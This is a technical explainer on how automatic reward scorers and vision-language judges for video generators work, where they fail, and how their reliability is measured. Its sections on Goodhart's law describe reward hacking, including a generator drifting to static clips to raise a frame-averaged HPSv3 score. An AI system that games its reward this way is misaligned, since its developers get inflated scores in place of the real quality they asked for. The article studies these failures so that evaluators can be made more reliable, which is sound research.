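# How Reliable Are Automatic Rewards for Video Generators? Frame Rate, Resolution and Saturation in CLIP-Style Scorers and Vision-Language Judges

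## How a video generator is trained against an automatic score

A video generator is a model that produces a short clip from a text prompt and sometimes a starting image or an existing video. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned videos. A shorter phase, called post-training, then adjusts the generator so that its clips follow prompts more closely, move more plausibly and look better to people. Much of post-training now uses automatic scores. A second model, the evaluator, gives each generated clip a numerical score, called a reward, and the training procedure changes the generator to increase it.

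Three kinds of evaluator are in common use. CLIP-style scorers are named after CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and they score single frames, usually by how well they match the prompt. A VLM judge is a general vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) instructed to rate or compare clips. Video reward models usually start from a vision-language model too, but they learn to score from human judgments of generated videos. With any of them, training raises the score without checking whether it is right, so the generator can learn to exploit the score's defects. Such defects are common. The score can change with a clip's frame rate or resolution, fail to reflect faults that people notice at once, and level off so that it no longer distinguishes good clips from better ones.

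### From noise to frames

Most current generators work on a compressed version of the video. *Wan* (2025) reports that the autoencoder in the open Wan family shrinks a clip by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in both height and width. The first frame gets its own time position and each later position covers four frames, so 81 frames become 1 + 80/4 = 21 positions, as *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) calculates. The compressed array at each position is called a latent frame, and for a 480 × 832 pixel video it is a grid of 60 × 104 cells.

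To train the network, developers mix clean latents $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the data. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) describes this method, called flow matching, for Wan2.1. To generate a video, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t = 1$, uses the network's prediction to move the latents a short way towards clean data, and repeats this step, typically 16 to 50 times. A decoder then turns the finished latents into pixels. Diffusion models, which predate flow matching, rest on different theory, but Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *DanceGRPO* that the sampling step in both is the network's output times a step size.

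The training described so far teaches the network to imitate its data without regard to quality. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training, points out that the average web video is often blurry, static or badly composed.

### One training step

The most prominent way to train a video generator against a reward is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) credits Flow-GRPO with the first successful use on visual generators and describes explosive growth since mid-2025. GRPO is still in use, for example by the Meituan LongCat Team for the talking avatars in the *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026).

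Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), for example, trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*. For each prompt, the generator produced a group of 16 videos, or rollouts, each with 81 frames of 480 × 832 pixels at 16 frames per second, or about five seconds. The evaluator scored all 16, and the training procedure then made the generator a little more likely to produce videos like those that scored high and a little less likely to produce videos like those that scored low. They ran 220 such steps on 16 H100 GPUs.

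A flow-matching sampler is normally deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same video, and training has no probability to raise. GRPO implementations therefore add fresh noise during sampling. A noisy denoising step draws the next latents from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, and training can compute and change the probability of that draw. Xue and colleagues treat denoising as a sequence of decisions with a single reward at the end, which they assign to every step. They also start all rollouts for a prompt from the same initial noise. When they gave each rollout different initial noise, training on video became unstable and led to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

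Later systems add noise at fewer steps. The first LongCat generator, described in the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), adds it at only one of 16 denoising steps, chosen from the first six, so any difference in score between two rollouts comes from that step. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses a similar scheme and argues that it also makes scores more reliable, because deterministic steps produce cleaner videos.

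The comparison within the group is a short formula. If rollout $i$ receives the score $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the group size and std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage pulls the network's prediction towards the random deviation that occurred in that rollout, and a negative one pushes it away. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* derives this explicitly: after some reweighting, the update is proportional to the advantage times the injected noise. So GRPO amounts to a random search, in which the evaluator contributes one number per video and no account of what was good or bad about it. Two safeguards usually limit the size of the move. A clipping rule caps the effect of any single update, and a penalty holds the generator near its starting point. Xue and colleagues dropped the penalty after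 finding that it made little difference.

Suppose four rollouts score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. The mean is 0.73, the standard deviation is about 0.022, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 0.10 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. An evaluator can therefore score every clip far too high, or be biased against whole categories of prompt, without affecting the advantages, provided that the error is the same for every rollout in the group. Such an evaluator would still be useless for comparing two generators on different prompts. Conversely, a score that ranks generators correctly on average may be too coarse to order 16 similar clips from one of them.

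If the gaps were ten times smaller, with scores running from 0.727 to 0.733, the advantages would still run from −1.34 to 1.34. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so if they are only noise in the evaluator, that noise affects the update as strongly as real differences would. The LongCat team instead divided by the largest standard deviation found in any group of the batch. If the two groups above were in one batch, the one with the smaller gaps would get a tenth of the weight. The version of GRPO in the survey by Li, Gu and colleagues subtracts the mean but does not divide. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes Pref-GRPO, a variant without absolute scores in which the evaluator compares the rollouts in pairs and each rollout's reward is its share of wins.

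The clips scored during training often take less compute to generate than the clips users will see. In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained the generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 on groups of four rollouts, each with 81 frames of 352 × 624 pixels and 20 denoising steps, then tested it at 121 frames, 480 × 864 pixels and 40 steps. The reward came from a frozen vision-language model that answered five yes/no questions about sampled frames. A score that depends on resolution or the number of denoising steps may therefore measure something slightly different in training from what matters afterwards.

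### The price of human ratings

Training a video generator takes more scores than people could practically supply. LongCat-Video's training used 64 prompts per update, four videos per prompt and 500 updates, which makes 128,000 videos. For its evaluation, the same team had three annotators rate each video and added two more if they disagreed strongly. At three ratings per video, the training run would have needed at least 384,000 ratings. The human evaluation in the *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* gathered 33,051 valid votes to rank six systems, which at that rate would cover about 43 of the 500 updates.

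Delay is as much of an obstacle as cost. The current generator produces the rollouts during training, so nobody can rate them in advance, and the GPUs would sit idle while annotators worked. An automatic evaluator avoids this delay. Human judgments are still used, but earlier and in smaller amounts, to train a video reward model. Li, Gu and colleagues note that reliable supervision is especially scarce for properties that unfold over time, which is why developers rely on proxies for them. Motion is also what a single frame shows least well.

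### Other uses of the same score

GRPO is one of several ways to use a reward. The simplest is best-of-N selection: generate N videos for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged, so the score only determines which of its clips is kept. Selection can also be used during training. In an experiment on images, Xue and colleagues drew up to 256 samples per prompt and trained on only the eight best and eight worst. Larger pools sped up learning but required much more sampling.

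Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of videos made from the same prompt, with one labelled the winner and the other the loser. Training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against a frozen copy of the original generator. A diffusion model cannot directly compute the probability of a finished video, so in practice the loss uses denoising errors instead. Either human annotators or an automatic evaluator can label the pairs. VideoDPO, one of the methods in the survey by Li, Gu and colleagues, ranks several generated videos per prompt with an automatic score and gives more weight to pairs with a wide gap in score. If the score ranks a pair wrongly, the generator trains on a wrong label. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), the paper behind the widely used reward model VideoAlign, includes a flow-matching version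 of DPO called Flow-DPO.

If the evaluator is differentiable, training can also pass gradients from the score back through the decoder and the denoising steps into the generator. The gradient gives the generator far more information than a single number, because it shows how each pixel would have to change for the score to rise. Wang and colleagues explain that this takes a lot of memory, because the evaluator, the decoder and the chain of denoising steps must all be kept there, and that repeatedly multiplying derivatives along the chain can amplify unstable gradients. Some methods pass gradients back through only the last few denoising steps.

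These methods differ in how strongly they optimise the reward. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, Xue and colleagues raised an automatic aesthetic score from 0.239 to 0.365 with GRPO and to 0.357 with reward gradients, while their version of DPO reached only 0.241. Because the methods were trained to increase this same score, the figures don't measure how much the pictures improved.

### Goodhart's law and three kinds of failure

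Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people or training procedures start to aim at it. Every score reflects both quality and error, so the highest-scoring video in a group of 16 rollouts is likely to be a good one whose score was also raised by error. If training reinforces the highest-scoring videos for hundreds of steps, the generator learns whatever reliably produces these errors as well as whatever produces quality. Li, Liang and colleagues apply the law to video GRPO and stress that the breakdown can occur even when the evaluator behaves reasonably in an offline test. An offline test uses a fixed set of videos, whereas training keeps producing new ones and favours those that score well.

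How much damage an error does depends on what sort of error it is.

A score can change when video quality does not. Li, Liang and colleagues grouped about 2,000 real stock videos by topic and compared the scores from VideoAlign with those from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model. Real footage should be of roughly equal quality whatever its topic, yet the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation relative to the mean) was as high as 55.84 for VideoAlign, against 3.4 for Qwen. The low figure alone does not show that Qwen is the better evaluator, because a judge that gave every clip the same score would have a coefficient of zero. In GRPO, an evaluator's bias towards certain topics cancels out as long as all rollouts share the topic. It matters when some rollouts drift from the prompt towards content that the evaluator scores highly.

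An evaluator can also saturate, meaning that it gives nearly equal scores to videos whose quality people can tell apart. Li, Liang and colleagues observed that scores within a group moved closer together as training went on. This could be saturation, or the rollouts may really have become alike, and only human comparison can settle which. Either way, the generator has little left to learn from that reward, and the standard formula scales the remaining noise in the scores up to the size of a normal training signal.

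A score can also rank the worse video higher. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* describes training a generator on HPSv3, a scorer of human preference for single images, averaged over the frames of a clip. With this reward alone, the generator drifted towards static video, and the team had to add a separate motion reward to counteract the drift. The report shows this with a visual example and gives no count, but the result makes sense, because an average over frames contains no term for movement and a still clip has no motion blur to lower its score. Motion collapse occurs when a generator raises its score by removing movement. More training makes it worse, because every update moves the generator further in the wrong direction.

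Which of these failures a bias causes depends on the clips being compared. The LongCat team found that its motion reward favoured certain colours, and switched to greyscale input to prevent this. If two clips move equally well, such a preference only adds a spurious difference between their scores, but it can rank a clip with poor motion above one with good motion if the worse clip has the favoured colour.

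## How CLIP-style scorers and vision-language judges turn a video into a number

A clip of 81 frames at 480 × 832 contains about 32 million pixels, which an evaluator reduces to one number or a handful. The evaluator discards much of the information before any neural network runs, by selecting some of the frames and shrinking them. A network then converts these frames into vectors, and a final step, called the readout, converts the vectors into a score. CLIP-style scorers run the network on each frame separately and average the results. VLM judges and video reward models process all the selected frames together with a written instruction, which makes it possible to compare one moment with another.

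### One frame at a time

CLIP, released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched images and captions further apart. CLIP scales both vectors to length one, so their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is the CLIP score of an image for a prompt.

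CLIP was made for images, so anyone who applies it to video has to decide which frames to score. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran image-only scorers on frames sampled at the same rate as for the video models it was testing. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video reward models, took six frames from a five-second clip. The LongCat team scored every frame. Two papers that report the same scorer on video may therefore have computed rather different quantities.

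To fit the chosen frames to the encoder, CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks each frame's shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. A 480 × 832 frame becomes 224 × 388, and the crop keeps the middle 224 columns, discarding 42% of the width. Six such squares hold about 301,000 pixels, less than 1% as many as the clip has.

With $n$ chosen frames $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and a prompt $x$, the score of the video is

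$$S(x,V)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x,f_i),\qquad s(x,f)=T\;E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(f)$$

where $E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ are the two encoders and $T$ is a constant, called the temperature, that CLIP learns in training. The temperature doesn't affect which of two images scores higher, but it sets how much a small difference in cosine counts. If $T$ is 100, a difference of 0.01 becomes a gap of one point.

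Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, kept the formula for $s$ but fine-tuned a large CLIP model on more than 500,000 choices that users of a web app had made between two images generated for their own prompts. The fine-tuned model, PickScore, predicted held-out choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 60.8% for the same model without fine-tuning. People who had not written the prompt scored 68.0%. Random guessing gets 56.8% on this measure, which gives partial credit for ties. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose the prettier image, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well.

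Two other scorers from those years are still in use. HPSv2 (2023) is another CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences, using 798,000 choices. The LAION aesthetic predictor (2022) doesn't use the prompt. It feeds CLIP's image vector into a small network that rates how attractive the picture is, so a video of the wrong subject can still get the highest score.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with a much larger network, the seven-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B, and adds a small network that outputs the score. It resizes images to roughly the area of a 448 × 448 square and keeps the aspect ratio, so a widescreen frame loses detail but isn't cropped. It still takes one image at a time, so on video it works like any other CLIP-style scorer. In training, it predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, which reduces the effect of pairs that annotators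 may have mislabelled. On the HPSv3 test set, the larger network raised accuracy from 63.5% to 76.3%, and predicting the spread added only another 0.6 points.

Ma and colleagues measured the share of image pairs that each scorer ranked the same way people did. The table gives their results.

| Scorer | Year | What it computes for one frame | HPSv3 test pairs | ImageReward test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
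| CLIP | 2021 | Cosine with the prompt | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 2022 | Small network on the image vector, no prompt | 59.9% | 57.4% |
| PickScore | 2023 | Cosine with the prompt, after preference training | 65.6% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | Cosine with the prompt, after preference training | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Small network on a vision-language model | 76.9% | 66.8% |

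HPSv3 leads by more than 11 points on pairs from its own dataset but by only about one point on pairs from an older dataset, ImageReward, where it gets a third wrong. The scorers also aren't fully independent of one another. To give HPSv3 examples of high quality, Ma and colleagues collected about 58,000 photographs, choosing the top 10% in each category according to the aesthetic predictor. Photographs which that predictor overrates were therefore more likely to be included as good examples.

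### What an average over frames leaves out

Addition gives the same result in any order. If $\pi$ is any reordering of the $n$ frames, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x,f_{\pi(i)})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x,f_i)$$

so a scorer that averages over a fixed set of frames gives exactly the same score to a clip played forwards, backwards or in random order. No amount of preference training on single images can change this, because the loss of order happens in the averaging.

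For CLIP score and PickScore the loss goes further. Both are linear in the image vector, so the average of the scores equals the score of the average vector:

$$S(x,V)=T\;E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_{\text{img}}(f_i)\Big)$$

The evaluator in effect compares the prompt with one blended image vector. That vector could be much the same for a clip in which a dog turns into a cat halfway through and a clip in which both animals stand side by side.

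An average also never exceeds its largest term, so a clip that repeats another clip's highest-scoring frame 81 times scores at least as high as the original. It scores strictly higher if the original's frames differed in score. This explains why the LongCat team saw a drift towards static video when it trained on HPSv3 alone. Holding a good frame is the best strategy for a mean of per-frame scores, so the drift doesn't require any odd weakness in HPSv3.

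The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* uses two versions of HPSv3, called HPSv3-general and HPSv3-percentile. HPSv3-general replaces the user's prompt with the fixed text "A high-quality image" and averages over all frames. The text is the same for every video, so the score can only reflect how the frames look. HPSv3-percentile uses the video's own caption but averages only the top-scoring 30% of frames, because a caption describes the whole clip while a frame shows one instant. If the caption describes a woman opening a door and walking into a garden, the early frames contain no garden, and averaging over all frames would penalise the clip for following the caption.

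For a 93-frame clip, the length LongCat generates at its lower resolution, the top 30% is 28 frames. The other 65 don't affect the result as long as they score lower than those 28. This removes much of the penalty on change, but a clip that matches its caption for under a third of its length can score as well as one that matches throughout. Sorting the frames by score discards their order, just as averaging does, and a frozen clip that repeats a moving clip's best-scoring frame still scores at least as high as the moving clip.

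Reordering a clip can change its CLIP-style score when the scorer uses only some of the frames. Li, He and colleagues cut clips into six segments and rearranged them so that no segment stayed in place. Averaging PickScore over all 81 frames would have given each original the same score as its shuffled copy. They sampled six frames instead, and the scores almost never tied, with the original scoring higher in 45.0% of the pairs.

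A sampler picks frames by position, so shuffling a video's segments changes which frames it picks. Suppose it takes frames 1, 17, 33, 49, 65 and 81, and the last segment moves to the front. Position 1 now holds something like frame 68, which the sampler skipped before, and the sampler may miss the old frame 1 in its new position. The averages before and after shuffling therefore cover different sets of frames, and one set may happen to be sharper or closer to the prompt. This can change PickScore's scores even though PickScore is not sensitive to order.

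### How a clip reaches a vision-language model

A vision-language model can in principle do better because its layers can combine information from different frames, but the clip must first fit into the model's input.

The evaluator's code samples frames at a fixed rate or takes a fixed number from each clip. VideoReward, the reward model that the previous section called VideoAlign, takes two frames per second. Li, He and colleagues gave the general models GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B eight evenly spaced frames per clip. With a fixed number of frames, doubling a clip's length doubles the gaps between them, so the same walking pace looks twice as fast from one sampled frame to the next. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, which introduced VideoReward, reports that sampling at a constant interval significantly improved the model's motion scores, especially when clips differed in length.

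Each sampled frame is then shrunk, if necessary, to fit the pixel budget, the largest number of pixels per frame that the evaluator accepts. VideoReward works at about 448 × 448, or 200,704 pixels. Li, He and colleagues set exactly this limit for the two reward models they trained with the same design.

The 81-frame clip at 16 frames per second lasts 5.06 seconds, so sampling it at two frames per second keeps 10 frames and discards 71. Each remaining frame has 399,360 pixels, about twice the budget. Qwen2-VL, the model family VideoReward belongs to, also requires both sides to be multiples of 28, so each frame is shrunk to 336 × 588, or 197,568 pixels. The 10 resized frames together have 6.1% as many pixels as the original clip. If the clip were 720 × 1280, the same budget would reduce the pixel count to about 22% of the original for each frame and 2.7% for the whole clip.

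Next the model's vision encoder turns the pixels into tokens, the vectors that a language model processes in place of words. In Qwen2-VL, each token covers a block of 28 × 28 pixels, and the encoder merges frames in pairs. A frame of 336 × 588 has 12 × 21 = 252 blocks, so five pairs of frames give 1,260 tokens. The evaluator therefore scores the video using five time positions, compared with the 21 that the generator used to make it.

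Sampling and shrinking frames can hide defects. Ten evenly spaced frames out of 81 are about nine frames apart. If a hand grows a sixth finger for three frames, roughly a fifth of a second, the chance that any sampled frame shows it is about one in three, or about one in five with six sampled frames. Small details are also harder to see, because shrinking a 720p frame to the budget cuts its height and width by more than half. A face 40 pixels wide becomes about 19 pixels wide. The evaluator can only infer whether motion is smooth or jerky from frames half a second apart.

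The number of frames and the readout vary widely between models. The table lists what Li, He and colleagues used for the 81-frame clip. The spacing is the clip's length divided by the number of frames.

| Evaluator | Frames used | Share of 81 | Approximate spacing | How it produces a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore v1 and v1.1 | 48 | 59% | 0.1 s | Head that predicts human ratings |
| VisionReward | 24 | 30% | 0.2 s | Weighted sum of 64 yes/no answers |
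| VideoReward | 10 | 12% | 0.5 s | Head at three marker tokens |
| VideoScore2 | 10 | 12% | 0.5 s | Written analysis, then digits weighted by probability |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B and Flex-9B | 8 | 10% | 0.6 s | Written judgment |
| LiFT | 8 | 10% | 0.6 s | Written scores from 1 to 3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B as judges | 8 | 10% | 0.6 s | Expected digit |
| PickScore | 6 | 7% | 0.8 s | Average similarity to the prompt |

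All the models in the table except PickScore and the two general judges are video reward models. The models at the top of the table are not the best at judging motion, and a model's accuracy depends on much more than the number of frames it receives.

### The instruction and where the score comes from

The model receives text along with the frames. For a prompted judge, this text is a request for a rating and the generator's prompt. VideoReward's longer text defines visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, lists what to look for under each, and includes instructions to give largely static videos a low motion score and to rate from 0 to 10. However, VideoReward never writes a rating. A separate layer produces the score, which is not limited to that range and depends more on what the layer has learned from human choices than on the instructions.

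The earliest video reward models of this kind attached such a layer, called a scalar head, to the last token of the input. By then the model has processed the video, the instruction and the prompt, so all of them can affect every score. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* calls this context leakage, which means the same video can get a different visual-quality score when it comes with a different prompt.

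VideoReward avoids this by inserting three marker tokens, one for each kind of quality. In this type of language model, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. The markers for visual and motion quality come after the video but before the prompt, so the prompt cannot affect them. The marker for text alignment comes after the prompt and can use both. One shared linear layer then turns the final vector at each marker into a score. The model is small, with two billion parameters, and was trained on 182,000 comparisons between videos from 12 generators.

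Separate markers are a sound design, but they did little for accuracy. On VideoGen-RewardBench, a benchmark from the same paper, they raised accuracy on motion from 72.4% to 74.7% when ties were left out, lowered it on visual quality from 76.3% to 75.7%, and left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 73.6%. The better reason to use them is that a generator cannot raise its visual score through a quirk in how the model processes the prompt.

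A second readout turns the rating into a yes/no question, such as whether the video is free of distortions, and uses the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next word as the score. It needs no new layer, and because the probability can take any value between 0 and 1, two videos that would both get a "yes" can still score differently. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of three common designs, along with the last-token head and the marker tokens.

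VisionReward asks 64 yes/no questions about a video, converts each answer to 1 or 0, and adds them up with learned weights. A clip that barely passes a question therefore gets the same score on it as one that passes easily. But VisionReward also produces a list of answers that a person can check, unlike a scalar head, which outputs only a single number.

The most familiar way to get a score from a vision-language judge is to ask for a number and use the digit it writes. LiFT does this on a scale from 1 to 3. So few possible values produce many ties, and a group of 16 rollouts may contain only two or three different scores. A written digit also has no useful gradient, so methods that backpropagate from the score into the generator can't use it, though they can use scalar heads or probabilities.

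Before it writes a digit, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. Averaging over those probabilities gives the expected digit:

$$\bar d=\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\;p(d)$$

Suppose a judge gives one clip a probability of 0.2 for a 6, 0.6 for a 7 and 0.2 for an 8, and gives another clip 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The most likely digit is 7 for both, so the written scores tie. The expected digit, which is the average weighted by probability, is 7.0 for the first clip and 7.3 for the second, so the second scores higher. Li, He and colleagues used the expected digit, rescaled to 0–100, for both of their general judges and found that ties nearly disappeared. They could take the probabilities directly from Qwen3-VL. OpenAI's interface to GPT-4.1 returns only the ten most likely tokens, but for a single-digit answer these hold nearly all the probability.

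The expected digit turns the model's uncertainty into a finer score, but that uncertainty is not guaranteed to follow the quality of the video. When it doesn't, the extra decimals are not meaningful and a tie would be better.

VideoScore2 combines a written digit with its probability in a less fortunate way. The model first writes an analysis of the video and then gives a digit from 1 to 5 for each kind of quality. According to the formula in the paper, the final score is the most likely digit multiplied by its own share of the probability:

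$$\tilde y = d^{*}\times\frac{p(d^{*})}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}p(j)},\qquad d^{*}=\arg\max_{d}\,p(d)$$

This formula multiplies the most likely digit by its probability, which is different from calculating an expected value. If the model gives a clip a probability of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5, the expected digit is 4.4, but the formula gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. A second clip with a probability of 0.9 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 2 has an expected digit of 2.9 and gets 2.7 from the formula. The formula ranks the first clip lower because its probability is split more evenly between two digits, even though both of those digits are higher than either of the second clip's. The formula can also go below 1, although He and colleagues describe its range as 1 to 5.

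Even so, the formula raised accuracy on T2VQA-DB, a benchmark of paired videos, from 30.2% with whole digits to 50.6%. On VideoGen-RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.5%, and on the paper's own benchmark, whole digits matched human ratings slightly better. The large gain probably comes from breaking ties, which the expected digit would also do, without the reversals.

In the same paper, a version trained to write an explanation before scoring matched human ratings better than one trained to give scores alone (39.8% against 32.2%). But it was worse at picking the better of two videos, scoring 50.8% against 54.7% on one paired benchmark and 52.4% against 58.6% on the other. GRPO depends on the ranking of videos, not their absolute ratings, so the explanations seem a poor choice for training a generator. Most explanations in VideoScore2's training data are also long, at between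 200 and 600 words. At that length, scoring the 128,000 videos of LongCat's training run would mean generating at least 25 million words.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A scalar head starts out with arbitrary weights, and training has to give its output a meaning. VideoScore learned by regression: annotators rated each video, and training reduced the squared difference between their ratings and the model's output. Most newer reward models learn from comparisons. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It gives each video a score $r$ and assumes that people prefer video A to video B with probability

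$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The loss for a pair with winner $w$ and loser $l$ is $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. It is large when the model scores the loser higher and shrinks towards zero as the winner pulls ahead. PickScore's training uses the same probability, so PickScore and VideoReward differ much less in how they learn than in what they receive as input.

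The same VideoReward annotators both rated single videos and chose between pairs, so the two approaches could be compared directly. Excluding ties, Bradley-Terry reached an overall accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 70.2% for regression. Annotators can often say which of two videos they prefer even when they give both the same rating, and only the comparison records that preference.

Only the difference $r_A-r_B$ enters the loss, so the scores have no fixed zero. If annotators only compare videos made for the same prompt, the loss doesn't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. The model might add two points to every video of a beach, and no training pair would correct it. This offset cancels out in GRPO, but it distorts any filter that applies one threshold to videos from many prompts. Lian and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both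 videos to share a prompt, and they trained their own reward model with pairs from different prompts.

The basic model also has no place for a tie. One can drop tied pairs, but then nothing in training tells the model that two videos are about equally good, and it often gives them clearly different scores. VideoReward uses an extension with a third outcome and a constant $\theta>1$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}}$$

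$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A})}$$

The three probabilities add up to one, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of whatever the annotator chose. With $\theta=1$, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to the basic one. VideoReward sets $\theta=5$. Two videos with equal scores then have a two-thirds chance of a tie and a one-sixth chance of a win for either side. A has a 50% chance of winning when its score leads by $\ln 5\approx 1.6$, and an 80% chance when it leads by 3. Training on a pair labeled a tie pulls the two scores together, because the probability of a tie is highest when they are equal.

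*Reward Lightning* (2026), a later paper on faster video generation, adopts the same loss for the same reason. PickScore handles ties more simply, by counting a tie as half a win for each image, which also pulls the scores together. Lian and colleagues do the same, but only for pairs in which both videos passed inspection. Two videos that both failed may have failed to very different degrees, in which case labelling them equal would train the model on a false label.

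Adding the extra outcome raised accuracy with ties included from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality on VideoGen-RewardBench, while accuracy on pairs with a clear winner fell from 77.1% to 76.3%. So the model became better at detecting when two videos are about equal, but no better at predicting which one people prefer when they are not. In GRPO, this helps when some rollouts are better than the rest, because giving the rest near-equal scores keeps the updates from favouring some of them over others at random.

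### Several scores, one reward

VideoReward gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, but training usually needs a single score. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, which introduced VideoReward, used a validation set to put the three scores on a common scale and then averaged them. For GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of short clips from mostly older generators, it instead reduced the frames to 256 × 256 and used the text-alignment score alone as the overall score, because the clips looked and moved so differently from VideoReward's training clips. When Li, He and colleagues trained a generator, they gave text alignment twice the weight of each of the other two scores.

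Adding up raw scores has a trap in it. If motion scores vary by 2 points within a group and visual scores by 0.2, motion decides the ranking almost alone, whatever the weights were meant to achieve. The LongCat team combined its rewards after computing the advantages instead:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,A_{i,k}$$

where $A_{i,k}$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ under reward $k$ and $w_k$ is that reward's weight. Each advantage has already been divided by a measure of that reward's own spread, so a reward on a larger scale gains no extra influence. A still clip that does well on HPSv3 then loses ground through its motion advantage, and how much ground depends on a weight that someone has to choose.

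## How the reliability of an evaluator is measured

The two main ways to check an evaluator are to compare its scores with human judgments of the same videos, and to change one property of a video and see whether the score responds as it should. Comparison with human judgments is far more common, but its results depend heavily on how it treats ties and on how well people agree with one another.

### Pairs of videos with human labels

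In most tests, annotators watch two videos made for the same prompt and say which is better, while the evaluator scores each video separately. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator gave the higher score to the video people preferred. Without ties, guessing gives 50%.

GenAI-Bench, an early source of such pairs, came from a public website. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor enters a prompt, sees clips from two unnamed generators side by side, and votes for the left, the right, a tie or "both are bad". The video part of the benchmark has 1,891 pairs from ten open generators. The clips last at most 2.5 seconds, so the benchmark tests evaluators on videos very different from those that generators make now.

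*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* introduced VideoGen-RewardBench to cover newer generators. It has 26,457 pairs from 12 generators and 420 prompts, with clips of four to six seconds. Three annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality, text alignment and overall quality, and a reviewer settled disagreements. The pairs reuse only 4,923 videos, so each video appears in about 11 pairs on average. One badly scored video can therefore affect about 11 results, and the number of pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence.

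MJ-Bench-Video is smaller, and its pairs come from more varied sources. In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 1,496 pairs from an existing preference dataset, made 1,910 by animating pairs of still images, and generated 2,015 from text. Three vision-language models first rated the videos on five aspects, including safety and bias, and Tong and colleagues removed any pair whose two videos got identical ratings on every aspect. Annotators then judged the remaining pairs on the same aspects and chose an overall winner. The filter removes the pairs that such models find hardest to separate, so the benchmark probably makes vision-language judges look more reliable than they are.

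### Ties from annotators and ties from evaluators

Annotators often call a pair a tie. The public leaderboard for KwaiVGI's *VideoGen-RewardBench* reports accuracy both with and without these pairs. When it includes ties, it treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, tries every possible threshold, and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

This search raises the level that an evaluator can reach without any skill. If annotators called a share $p$ of the pairs ties, random scores can reach about

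$$\max\left(p,\ \frac{1-p}{2}\right)$$

because the search can pick a threshold so large that every pair counts as a tie, or one so small that none does. On motion quality, random scores reach 59.07%, which means that annotators called about 59% of the pairs ties. VideoScore, LiFT and VisionReward get between 59.03% and 59.05%, no better than calling every pair a tie. Without ties, VisionReward gets 61.0%, so it does detect something about motion. VideoReward does better by both measures and reaches 66.0% with ties included.

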